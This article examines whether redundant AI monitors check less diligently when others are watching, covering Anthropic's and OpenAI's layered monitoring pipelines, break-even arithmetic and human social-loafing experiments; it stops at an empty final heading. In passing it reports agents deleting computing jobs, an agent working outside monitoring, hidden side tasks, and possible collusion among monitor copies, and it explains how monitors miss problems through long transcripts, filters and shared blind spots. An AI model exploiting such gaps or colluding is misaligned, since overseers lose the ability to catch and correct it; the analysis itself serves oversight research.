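# Do redundant AI monitors become less diligent when they know others are watching?

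## What redundant monitoring is and how its parts can fail

A monitor is a person or an AI model that examines another system's actions or outputs and flags problems. A flag may trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Redundant monitoring means using more than one monitor on the same AI system, so that one can catch what another missed. Two or more monitors that check the same actions or outputs form a monitor ensemble. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are still unclear.

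AI models now do most of this monitoring. AI companies run large numbers of agents, which are models that use tools, write code and work for hours without supervision, and staff can read only a small fraction of what the agents do. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors have become the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build those monitors from their own models.

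Adding monitors helps only to the extent that each one keeps checking. People who inspect alongside others often check less carefully than they do alone. Whether AI monitors do the same is a newer question, and there is little direct evidence so far.

### A layered system in use

One of the fullest public descriptions of such a system is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which the developer of the Claude models published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The main pipeline works after the fact, on records of what agents did for Anthropic's own staff. It runs in this order:

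1. A completion-only monitor, itself a Claude model (Opus 4.6), reads the agent's reasoning and output but not the prompt. It covers all such output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use.
2. A prompt-and-completion monitor, also Opus 4.6, reads the instructions as well. It takes a 25% sample of the steps in which that common software acts through a tool, much thinner samples of other traffic, and everything that the completion-only monitor flagged.
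3. A filter removes common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying of the cases that remain.
4. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week (a trajectory is the record of an agent's work on a task) and escalate the ones that need it.

The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had moved the prompt-and-completion monitor to a newer model, Opus 4.8, and that researchers were still reading about 50 trajectories a week. OpenAI stacks its monitors in much the same way. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also runs a parallel system over all external use of its GPT-6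 Astra model that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

These systems combine parallel redundancy, in which monitors check the same item at the same time without seeing each other's verdicts, with sequential redundancy, in which they check it one after another. An agent's step that happens to be in both of Anthropic's samples gets two separate readings, which is close to parallel redundancy. A step that the completion-only monitor flags goes through further checks in sequence.

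Counting the layers of a chain overstates its redundancy, because later stages review only what earlier ones pass on. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan looked for markers such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, about 2% of the total. Claude could not catch anything the scan had missed in the other 98%, however carefully it read.

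A filtering stage has the opposite limitation, since it can lose a detection but never add one. In Anthropic's pipeline, the filter discards 95% of what the prompt-and-completion monitor flags. When staff slipped five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise (a mock attack) into a day's traffic, four reached the end of the pipeline, though five is a very small number to judge a filter by. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic says the likely reason is that the filter concentrates on high-risk scenarios, which would mean the misses came from its design and not from reduced diligence. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how the changes affect detection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says it is unclear whether developers test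 their escalation and review stages thoroughly enough.

In a chain, it also matters what information each monitor receives about the ones before it. A check is blinded if it is made without seeing the earlier monitor's verdict. Deleting the verdict from the file may not be enough, because how a case arrives can reveal it. For example, a researcher who opens one of the week's 50 trajectories knows that earlier stages found it suspicious. The prompt-and-completion monitor is easier to blind because it receives a mix of flagged traffic and random samples, and nothing has to indicate which is which.

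### Counting hits and false alarms

A monitor's detection rate is the share of real problems it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Discrimination, written J, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything detects 100% of problems but also flags 100% of harmless items, so its J is zero, the same as the expected J from flagging items by coin toss.

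The counts below are invented for illustration. They show how one monitor handles 1,000 items under three conditions. Of these items, 100 have a real problem and 900 are harmless.

| Condition | Problems flagged (of 100) | Harmless items flagged (of 900) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full examination | 90 | 180 | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Full examination, higher threshold | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
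| Less examination | 80 | 180 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |

The threshold is the degree of suspicion at which the monitor raises a flag. A monitor with a higher threshold reads as closely as before but requires stronger evidence, so it raises 10 fewer correct flags and 90 fewer false ones. If it instead examines cases less closely, it misses the same number of additional problems without reducing false flags. Someone who tracked only missed problems would see the same decline in both cases and might call both carelessness. Yet a higher threshold can be sensible when human reviewers have time for only a few dozen cases a week.

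J separates the two conditions clearly here only because the shift in threshold is modest. Suppose the monitor gives every item a suspicion score, and the scores of problem items and harmless items form two bell curves of equal width. The first two rows then describe the same monitor at two thresholds. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to 3% would lower detection to about 60% and J to 0.57, even if the monitor read just as closely. So a fall in J is good evidence of poorer checking only when the false-alarm rates are similar, or when someone has measured the monitor at several thresholds.

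### Three failures that leave the same record

An agent might delete a log file it was told to keep and add a comment that it was clearing out temporary files. If two monitors review the work one after the other and both return "no problem", the second verdict could have come about in three ways.

In effort loss, the second monitor examined less of the transcript than it would have alone. It read the start and the agent's closing summary but skipped the middle, where it would have caught the deletion.

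Deference means adopting another monitor's verdict instead of doing one's own examination. Here the second monitor saw the earlier "no problem" and repeated it, though it may have opened the whole transcript. Deference requires seeing another monitor's verdict, so it should not arise between truly parallel monitors.

Monitors have correlated errors when they fail on the same items more often than independent monitors would. In this version, both monitors read every step, noticed the deletion, and wrongly believed the agent's comment. The risk is clearest when the monitors are copies of one model, as the two in Anthropic's April pipeline were. Monitors can also share a blind spot because they read the same material. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations,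 partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Two monitors that read only text will both miss a plan that never appears in the text.

Deference, skimming and shared blind spots all produce the same log of verdicts, but they need different remedies. Hiding the first verdict prevents deference, but it doesn't fix a shared blind spot or stop a monitor from skimming because it knows another monitor exists. Switching to a different model may fix the blind spot without reducing the skimming. Requiring the monitor to open every file addresses skimming, but a monitor that accepts the agent's excuse will still accept it after reading more files. Telling the failures apart requires seeded tests, in which someone plants a known problem in the normal stream of work to see whether monitors catch it. Anthropic's five inserted transcripts were a small seeded test of its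 filter, and a fuller design can separate all three failures.

Two other failures can be mistaken for lost vigilance. One is a gap in coverage, where no monitor was looking. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all occurred in a type of traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. It also reports that an agent deleted many jobs while running entirely outside the automated monitoring. More diligence from the existing monitors would have changed little. The other failure is collusion, in which a monitor sees the problem and deliberately covers for the system it is watching. Anthropic staged several small scenarios that might tempt a Claude monitor to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and observed nothing concerning. It adds that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that it relied largely on another Claude model to grade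 them.

Psychologists use the term social loafing for a fall in individual effort when people work on a task together rather than alone, and diffusion of responsibility for a weaker sense of having to act because others could. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. For example, an inspector may examine a part thoroughly, see something odd, and leave it to a colleague to report. In the table's terms, this inspector has raised the threshold without examining less.

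### What effort can mean for a language model

A language model's effort can be measured from the outside by how much reasoning it writes before its verdict, how many tool calls it makes, and how much of the available evidence (files, logs, earlier steps) it opens. These measures don't require the model to have anything like tiredness or boredom. It is better to measure the threshold for flagging separately, for the reasons above, though people tend to treat it as part of effort because a monitor that flags less looks lazier.

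By these measures, some layers of an ensemble cannot vary their effort. An activation probe and a scan for IP addresses each run the same computation on every input, and neither can take other monitors into account. A model-based reviewer, however, can write two lines of reasoning or two pages, and an investigative agent can open every log or none. If knowing about other monitors reduces effort anywhere in OpenAI's stack, it would have to be in layers like these, which do the most thorough examination.

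More reasoning does not automatically improve checking, though. During the rollout of Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced a prompt-and-completion monitor that answered at once with one that reasoned in writing first, and ran both on the same tests. On 69 transcripts from the Minimal-LinuxBench benchmark in which Mythos Preview had achieved a side objective, detection rose from 70% to 93%. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden side task, it rose from 89% to 94% when the agent had not used extended thinking and from 94% to 97% when it had. The new monitor also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, compared with 0.3% for the old one.

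That last figure matters because a monitor that flags more readily will also catch more attacks. The bell-curve model gives a rough way to check whether this explains the gains. If all the flags on ordinary traffic were false alarms, and the newer monitor read no better than the older one but had a lower threshold, detection should have reached about 95% and 98% on the two SHADE-Arena sets and about 83% on Minimal-LinuxBench. The SHADE-Arena predictions are slightly higher than Anthropic's measurements, but the Minimal-LinuxBench prediction is well short of the 93% that Anthropic found. So the written reasoning seems to have improved the examination itself on Minimal-LinuxBench, while a lower threshold would explain the whole gain on SHADE-Arena. This is only suggestive, because the calculation makes a convenient assumption about the shape of the scores and compares benchmark attacks with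 everyday traffic. On a third test, the 20 cases of MonitorBench Hard, the monitor that reasoned did marginally worse, at 87% against 90%.

The length of a monitor's reasoning is a useful measure only if the reasoning reflects what the monitor did. Anthropic read several of its monitors' reasoning traces and believes they are reasonably faithful and don't omit things the monitors noticed. Counts of tool calls and opened files don't depend on faithful reasoning because they record actions, but a monitor can open a file without using what it contains.

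A monitor can also examine a transcript less thoroughly for reasons unrelated to other monitors. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless transcript before the MonitorBench cases, detection by the monitor without written reasoning fell from 90% to 68%. With another 200,000 tokens after the cases as well, it fell to 5%, and detection by the monitor with written reasoning fell to 32%. Anthropic considers the longest version less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times over a single transcript. These tests measured AI monitors, but they varied the length of the transcript. An experiment on loafing has to keep the transcripts identical and change only what the monitor knows about who else is checking.

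## How much effort loss cancels the gain from an extra monitor

A second monitor can still be worth adding even if monitors check less when others are also watching, because two slightly careless monitors usually catch more than one careful one. We can calculate how much diligence they can lose before this advantage disappears, and the amount depends a lot on how good the monitors were to begin with.

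### The break-even rate

Let d stand for the detection rate of a monitor working alone. If two monitors with d = 0.80 work independently, both miss the same problem with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so at least one of them flags it with probability 0.96. For n monitors, the detection rate of the ensemble is

1 − (1 − d)^n

This formula applies when monitors work in parallel, a single flag is enough to raise the alarm, and a miss by one monitor doesn't change the chance that another misses. A chain in which the second monitor reads only what the first one flagged needs a different formula.

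Now suppose that knowing about the others lowers every monitor's rate from d to d′. The ensemble does exactly as well as one fully diligent monitor when 1 − (1 − d′)^n = d. Solving for d′ gives the break-even rate:

d′ = 1 − (1 − d)^(1/n)

Below that rate, the developer would have caught more with one monitor that believed it was alone.

| Detection rate alone | Break-even rate, two monitors | Break-even rate, three monitors | Share of its detections each of two monitors can lose |
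|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 41% |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 9% |

Very good monitors can lose less effort before adding a second one stops helping. If two monitors would each catch 80% of problems alone, both can slip to about 55% before the pair does worse than one at full effort. If each would catch 99%, they can only slip to 90%. A catch rate of 85% still looks respectable, but if both monitors drop to it from 99%, the pair misses 2.25% of problems, compared with 1% for one monitor at full effort.

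This lesson assumes that a lapse makes every monitor lose a similar share of its detections, as it would if each one skipped a random tenth of every transcript. If a lapse instead multiplies every monitor's misses by a similar factor, the comparison reverses. The 99% monitor's misses can grow tenfold (from 1% to 10%) before they cancel the gain from an extra monitor, while the 80% monitor's misses can only slightly more than double. Skimming seems closer to the first case, but that is uncertain.

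The pair can do worse than one monitor only if the original monitor also slackens, so the danger is that it relaxes because a second one exists. If the original still catches 80% of problems and the second catches only 10%, the pair catches 82%, and the money spent on the second monitor is mostly wasted.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate under the same rule, so an extra monitor can make discrimination worse even with no loss of effort. The invented monitor in the previous section had a J of 0.70 at full effort, from 90% detection and 20% false alarms. Two of them, with independent false alarms, detect 99% of problems but flag 36% of harmless items, which lowers J to 0.63. At that monitor's higher threshold (80% detection and 10% false alarms), adding a second monitor instead raises J from 0.70 to 0.77.

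### When each colleague takes 15% off

Diligence might keep falling as the ensemble grows. Suppose each added colleague cuts everyone's detection rate by 15%, so that a monitor at 0.80 alone works at 0.68 with one colleague and 0.58 with two. The ensemble then catches about 0.90 of problems with two monitors, 0.92 with three and 0.93 with four or five, after which the total slowly falls. It drops below the rate of a single monitor once there are thirteen. If the monitors start at 0.99, however, the same 15% cut means that adding even a second monitor lowers the total to 0.97, and no larger number brings it back to 0.99.

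The best-known argument that redundancy can backfire in this way concerns guards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more security forces around its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. An added guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and managers who feel safer might take more chances. Sagan also warned of "social shirking", in which people become less reliable because they believe others will take up the slack. Guards know about one another, whereas redundant parts in a machine, as Sagan points out, are usually "unaware of each other's existence" (quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

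*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal issue, reports that Sagan put a lone guard at 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Putting those figures through the reliability formula confirms the collapse Sagan described, and shows how much of it comes from subtracting a fixed number of points for each added guard instead of multiplying by a fraction.

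| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A loss of fifteen points is a fifth of what a lone guard contributes but all that each of five guards has left, so adding a sixth guard reduces the whole force's contribution to zero. Bunn proposed the multiplied versions and considers them more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't expect a collapse. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that people who add guards overlook shirking. But Bunn is right that no public data show how strong the effect is. An article in Institutional Investor presents the 75% and the 15% as research findings about witnesses who call the police,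 but Bunn treats them as assumptions.

Adding guards might even make each one more effective at first. Bunn cites guards at some American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A bigger force might persuade them to stay and fight.

The result also depends on whether there is a limit to how far effort falls. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's argument, assuming that a guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than needed and never goes below 55%. Under these assumptions, shirking alone wasted guards but did not stop the force from reaching the desired level of security. However, a force with 20% too many guards has only 84% of the strength it needs (1.2 × 0.7), and it has to grow to about 1.7 times the required size to make up the loss. An organisation that stopped hiring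 halfway would have paid for extra guards and ended up with weaker security than it had without them.

### Why a self-interested monitor would hold back

Sagan took shirking as a known habit of people. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives it from self-interest. Each member of a team chooses a personal miss rate, written α, and a lower α costs more effort. If everyone misses an error, the system crashes and every member suffers a penalty. Each member therefore tries to minimise

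(chance of an error) × (all members' miss rates multiplied together) × (penalty) + (cost of own effort)

Adding a team member lowers the product of miss rates, so the same effort prevents fewer crashes and each member puts in less of it. Cheng proves that individual miss rates always rise with team size. Whether the team gets worse overall depends on how quickly diligence becomes harder to increase.

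In the borderline case, the effort required is proportional to −ln α, where α is the miss rate, so halving the miss rate always takes the same extra effort, whether from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. Cheng's equation then gives the same overall chance of a crash for every team size. If one member alone would detect 80% of errors, two members settle at 55% each and three at 42%. These are the break-even rates, at which free-riding exactly cancels the benefit of redundancy.

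Extra members help if each further halving of a member's miss rate, α, takes more effort than the last. For example, if effort is proportional to 1/α, the team's detection rate rises from 0.80 with one member to 0.88 with two and 0.91 with three. Had each member kept working as hard as they would alone, the rates for two and three would have been 0.96 and 0.99. Adding members makes the team less reliable if each halving takes less effort than the last. Most careful reading probably gets harder as the remaining errors get subtler, in which case extra members would help, but Cheng's paper is purely theoretical and has no measurements to test this.

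Free-riding can also affect whether a monitor reports a problem it has found. Diekmann (1985) modelled this sort of choice in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and linked it to diffusion of responsibility. In the game, everyone receives a benefit b if at least one player acts, and nothing otherwise. Each player who acts loses c, which is smaller than b.

A lone player always acts, because b − c is better than nothing. With n players, acting still earns b − c for certain, while holding back earns b if at least one of the others acts. Suppose each player acts with probability p. All n − 1 others hold back with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), so holding back earns b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] on average. Players are willing to leave the choice to chance only if both options earn the same, which requires

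(1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the effort of acting, c, is a fifth of the benefit, b, this chance is 4% with two monitors, about 9% with three and about 13% with five.

| Players | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
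| Very many | close to 0 | close to 0.20 |

In this game, every player added after the first lowers the chance that someone acts. A lone player acts every time, so d is 1, the break-even rate is also 1, and any drop in effort is a net loss. The players don't gain by acting less often either, since each still expects to earn b − c, the same as from acting.

The game has other equilibria, in which one particular player always acts and the rest never do. In these, the group never misses a problem and only one player has to make the effort, but strangers who choose at the same moment have no way to agree on who that player should be. Naming a responsible person in advance would settle who acts.

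### How people play it in the laboratory

Experiments with people only partly support this theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of 2 to 12 play the dilemma for 20 rounds. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were more likely to contain at least one volunteer, which contradicts the theory. A version that allows for mistakes can accommodate this result, since a larger group has more people who might volunteer by accident.

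Kopányi-Peuker tested much bigger groups in a single round, with 648 participants in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. The formula predicts 5% in groups of 15 and less than 1% in the group of about 100, but 20% and 21% volunteered. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one. Only two groups had 39 members and two had about 100, so the success rate for the largest sizes rests on very few cases. The individual choices are better evidence, and they show no steady decline in volunteering as group size increases.

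People may hold back by waiting. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders chose in advance how long they would wait. Of those who were the only bystander, 61% helped at once, compared with 18% in groups of two and 11% in groups of four. The share who would never help rose less, from 25% to 29% and then 35%. Most of the people who held back were still willing to help, but hoped someone else would go first.

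Victims still got help more often in larger groups: 75% of the time with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four. The reliability formula predicts these results closely. If 71% of people in pairs and 65% in fours are eventually willing to help, the groups should succeed about 92% and 98% of the time. The share of willing people would have had to fall much further, to 50% in pairs and 29% in fours, to cancel the gain from extra bystanders. Campos-Mercade attributes the original model's failure to its assumption that everyone is alike. Roughly 30% of participants never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

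That explanation suggests that groups should do worse than individuals when nearly everyone is willing to act. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, tested this with 378 participants, who could pay €3 so that another person received €5. The experiment first identified the people who paid when only they could. It then placed them in pools of mostly willing or mostly unwilling partners and told them which pool they were in. When they again decided alone, about 85% paid in either pool. In groups, they paid less often when they had good reason to expect their partners to pay. In pairs, 69% paid if most of the pool was unwilling and 52% if most of it was willing, and in threes the figures were 60% and 40%.

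In a further round, participants stated what they would do for each possible mix of partners. When everyone in the pool was willing, a pair was 18 percentage points less likely to produce the payment than one person alone. When only one in six was willing, a pair was 19 points more likely to produce it. Individuals began to do better than pairs when about 83% of the pool was willing. This agrees with the arithmetic for very good monitors, where a smaller loss of effort is enough to cancel the gain from adding another. Reliable colleagues also seem to make people slack more.

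Campos-Mercade found a similar switching point, around 80%, in 80 earlier studies of bystanders. A lone person was more likely to help in 32 of them, and a group in 48. Campos-Mercade acknowledges that this match calls for some caution. A study that by chance overestimates how often lone people help will also overestimate their advantage over groups, so random error alone would produce part of the pattern.

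### Where AI monitors may differ

All of these experiments tested people, who gave something up by acting. When a language model reads a transcript, the developer pays for the computation. If the model gives nothing up by making an effort, it lacks the reason that Cheng's team members have to relax and Diekmann's players have to wait. Training can give a model a similar reason, for instance by rewarding short answers. A model might also check less for reasons unrelated to self-interest, such as having learned from human reviewers who relied on their colleagues. But the free-rider models alone give no grounds for expecting AI monitors to slack off. The break-even rate applies whatever causes the lapse.

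Guards can see each other, but an AI monitor can respond to other monitors only if its prompt, its training or the case file reveals that they exist. A developer can therefore sometimes build an ensemble whose monitors, like Sagan's machine parts, don't respond to one another.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, especially for copies of one model. If two copies each catch 0.80 of the bad items and miss the same ones, the pair also catches 0.80, and any loss of effort makes it worse than one diligent monitor. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the break-even rate is about 0.69 instead of 0.55.

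Shared errors can also look like reduced effort. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. Yet if 100 people had independently checked the switches, each with only a 5% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all of them would miss it was less than 1%. Either hardly anyone looked at the switches, or the people who did had the same reason to think the switches were installed correctly.

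## People who monitor side by side

Nobody can tell from the outcome whether NASA's hundred reviewers relied on one another, because the switches would have ended up upside down either way. An experiment can answer that kind of question by keeping the work the same and changing only what people believe about who else is doing it. Psychologists were running such experiments by the 1970s, first with tasks very unlike inspection and later with people supervising automated systems. All the evidence in this section comes from people working on the same task at the same time.

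### Shouting alone and together

In the 1880s, Max Ringelmann asked people to pull on a rope as hard as they could. People pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force. Eight people pulling together managed 248 kg, about half the total of eight separate pulls. Some of that shortfall may have come from poor coordination rather than reduced effort, since people who pull at slightly different moments or angles waste part of their strength.

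In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins named social loafing and found a simple way to separate lost effort from poor coordination. They first had groups of six male students clap and cheer as loudly as possible. Each person produced 71% as much sound pressure in a pair as alone, 51% in a group of four and 40% in a group of six. But sound waves can cancel each other and voices can fall out of sync, so these figures reflect both lost effort and poor coordination.

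In the second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they couldn't hear themselves or anyone else. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting too. Poor coordination couldn't affect these trials, so any drop had to come from reduced effort. Students shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting, and 74% when they believed five were. Real pairs reached 66% and real groups of six 36%. Reduced effort therefore explains roughly half of the shortfall in real groups.

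Parallel monitors don't have to synchronize, so the pseudo-groups are the better comparison. Suppose, very loosely, that monitors' detections fell by 18%, as these students' volume did. Two monitors who each catch 80% of problems alone would still do clearly better together than one alone, but two who each catch 95% alone would do only about as well as one.

The losses also leveled off quickly, from 18 points with the first imagined companion to only another 8 with the next four combined. A rope-pulling experiment from 1974 found a similar pattern. Blindfolded people pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was pulling, and at 85% when they believed two to six others were. Latané and colleagues had predicted this pattern, on the theory that each additional person matters less than the one before. It counts against Sagan's assumption that each added guard lowers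 the performance of all the others by the same number of points.

Shouting still differs from inspection because shouts add up, whereas one monitor's flag can be enough for the whole ensemble. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, cites a closer comparison by Harkins and Szymanski (1989). People watched a computer screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when working alone.

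### When effort seems to matter

Latané and colleagues offered several explanations. People may expect others to slack and refuse to work hard on their behalf, or they may aim for "enough" noise, which is easier to reach with help. The explanation that has lasted best is that when nobody can tell who contributed what, each of n members can expect only 1/n of the reward for their extra effort and no penalty for slacking.

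In 1993, Karau and Williams proposed a broader account, the collective effort model, alongside a meta-analysis of loafing studies. According to the summary in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), people work hard on a shared task only to the degree that they expect their effort to help produce something they value. For a monitor, closer reading has to make finding the problem likelier, the find has to change what the team achieves, and the monitor has to care about the team's result. A second monitor weakens the link between the find and the team's result, because a find adds nothing if the partner would have flagged the same item anyway. Cheng's equations contain much the same incentive, but in the psychological model effort depends on the monitor's belief about the partner, which may be wrong.

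In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch draw on the same meta-analysis to list the main conditions that strengthen loafing. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when the task seems to have little value, when a co-worker performs well, and when the members' contributions duplicate each other. Parallel monitoring duplicates contributions by design, and an organisation that chooses good monitors also gives each of them a capable co-worker. The organisation can more easily control whether each person's work is evaluated. When others can see each person's share, working together can even raise effort, because people work harder at simple, familiar tasks in front of others and may try to outdo them.

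The model also allows for social compensation, the opposite of loafing, in which people work harder in a group than they would alone because they care about the result and expect a weak partner to fall short. Campos-Mercade's participants loafed less when they expected unwilling partners, but they did not work harder than they would have alone. A monitor who did compensate would check hardest beside a colleague known for missing things.

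Research on emergencies made diffusion of responsibility famous. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students talked over an intercom from separate rooms and heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of the students who believed that only they could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before it ended. So did 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

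Each bystander is much less likely to report when others are present, but the victim's chance of getting at least one report may barely change. According to the reliability formula, two independent bystanders who each report 62% of the time would produce at least one report 86% of the time, and five at 31% would do so 84% of the time. Both figures are close to the 85% for a lone bystander. So even the classic demonstration doesn't imply that a victim is worse off with more witnesses, which fits the mixed results that Campos-Mercade found across bystander studies.

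### Operators who believe a partner is checking too

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have run experiments that are the closest human equivalent to a group of redundant AI monitors. Participants work in a simulated control room for a chemical plant and do three jobs at once: calculate orders for chemicals, open and close valves to exchange coolant, and supervise an automated system that manages a series of reaction chambers.

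On each trial of the supervision job, the automation displays a diagnosis and the action it intends to take, such as "temperature high" and a plan to cool the chamber. The participant can let this pass or check it against the raw data by clicking on each of two readings. If the participant does nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappears and another soon follows. A trial counts as fully cross-checked only if someone opens both readings. This measures effort the same way as counting the files an AI monitor opens.

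Cymek and colleagues randomly assigned 36 people, all but one students, to do this alone or with a partner. The partner sat at the next workstation behind a partition, and the two weren't allowed to talk. Each partner was solely responsible for their other two jobs but shared the supervision. The experimenters told them that only the pair's joint performance would count, and that if either caught an error, both would get credit. They told all participants that the automation was reliable but imperfect. It never failed during the 48 minutes, so the experiment could measure how much people checked but not how many errors they caught.

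| Who was checking | Trials fully cross-checked (of 144) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 | 59% |
| The two partners combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two partners, if each had checked as much as a lone person (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

Participants checked about a quarter less when they believed they had a partner, a statistically significant drop (p = .03). Pairs still covered more trials than lone participants, but that difference was not significant (p = .18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain from a second person.

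That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The last row of the table shows what two independent people would have covered without any loafing, and the pairs kept about half of that possible gain (13 extra trials out of 25). Two partners match a lone worker's 78% if each reaches 53%, and these partners reached 59%. A non-significant result from so few people cannot show that pairs are no better than individuals. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because the test apparently counted each pair's score twice, once for each member. Its degrees of freedom imply 36 separate scores, but the study had only 36 people, and the members of each pair shared a score.

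Redundancy looks worse in the trend over the session than in the average. Lone participants checked slightly more as time went on, perhaps because they got quicker at the routine, while participants with partners checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of twelve blocks, but their lead mostly disappeared after that. Nobody knows whether they would have fallen behind over a full shift.

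Participants with partners did not report significantly lower motivation than those who worked alone, and did not rate their own performance any differently, so asking them would not have revealed the drop in checking. They also had two other jobs that nobody shared with them. Some may have moved their attention to those jobs, which is sensible if a colleague really is watching the chambers, so part of the drop may not be loafing. Cymek and colleagues collected results for those jobs but did not report them in the paper.

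### What changes when individuals expect feedback

People in the 2016 experiment were told both that they had a partner and that only the pair's result would count. Other experiments from the Berlin group separate these two conditions.

According to Cymek and colleagues, the first study in the series, by Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007), found that people who believed they had a partner cross-checked less and were more likely to miss automation failures. But people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair had hardly any room to do better, and the study couldn't show whether redundancy had helped.

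In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) divided 46 participants into three groups: people who worked alone, people who had a partner, and people who had a partner and were told that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back afterwards. Those who had a partner but weren't promised feedback cross-checked significantly less than the other two groups and were more prone to miss unexpected failures. Expecting individual feedback reduced this effect of having a partner.

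In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek then ran two tests that compared whole teams as well as individuals. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked the automation and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and the pairs together outperformed one person.

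Two people can still find more failures together than one person alone, even if each finds 25% fewer than they would alone. If the partners' misses are independent, the pair does no better than a lone person who finds about 89% of failures, since each partner then finds 67% and together they find 89%. If a lone person would find fewer than that, the pair does better. Finding no benefit from a second person therefore suggests either that people were very good at this task alone or that partners tended to miss the same failures. The second explanation is plausible because both partners were juggling the same distracting jobs.

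In the 2018 experiments, having a partner made people careless only when nobody would ever know who had checked what. Latané and colleagues had predicted this in 1979, suggesting that people would have no reason to relax in a group if their individual contributions were visible and rewarded.

Because the feedback was to come after the session, participants couldn't use it to correct their technique, so the improvement must have come from expecting someone to look at their results. It is unclear how long that expectation would last in a workplace, particularly if the promised feedback rarely arrived or had no consequences.

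### Two-person crews

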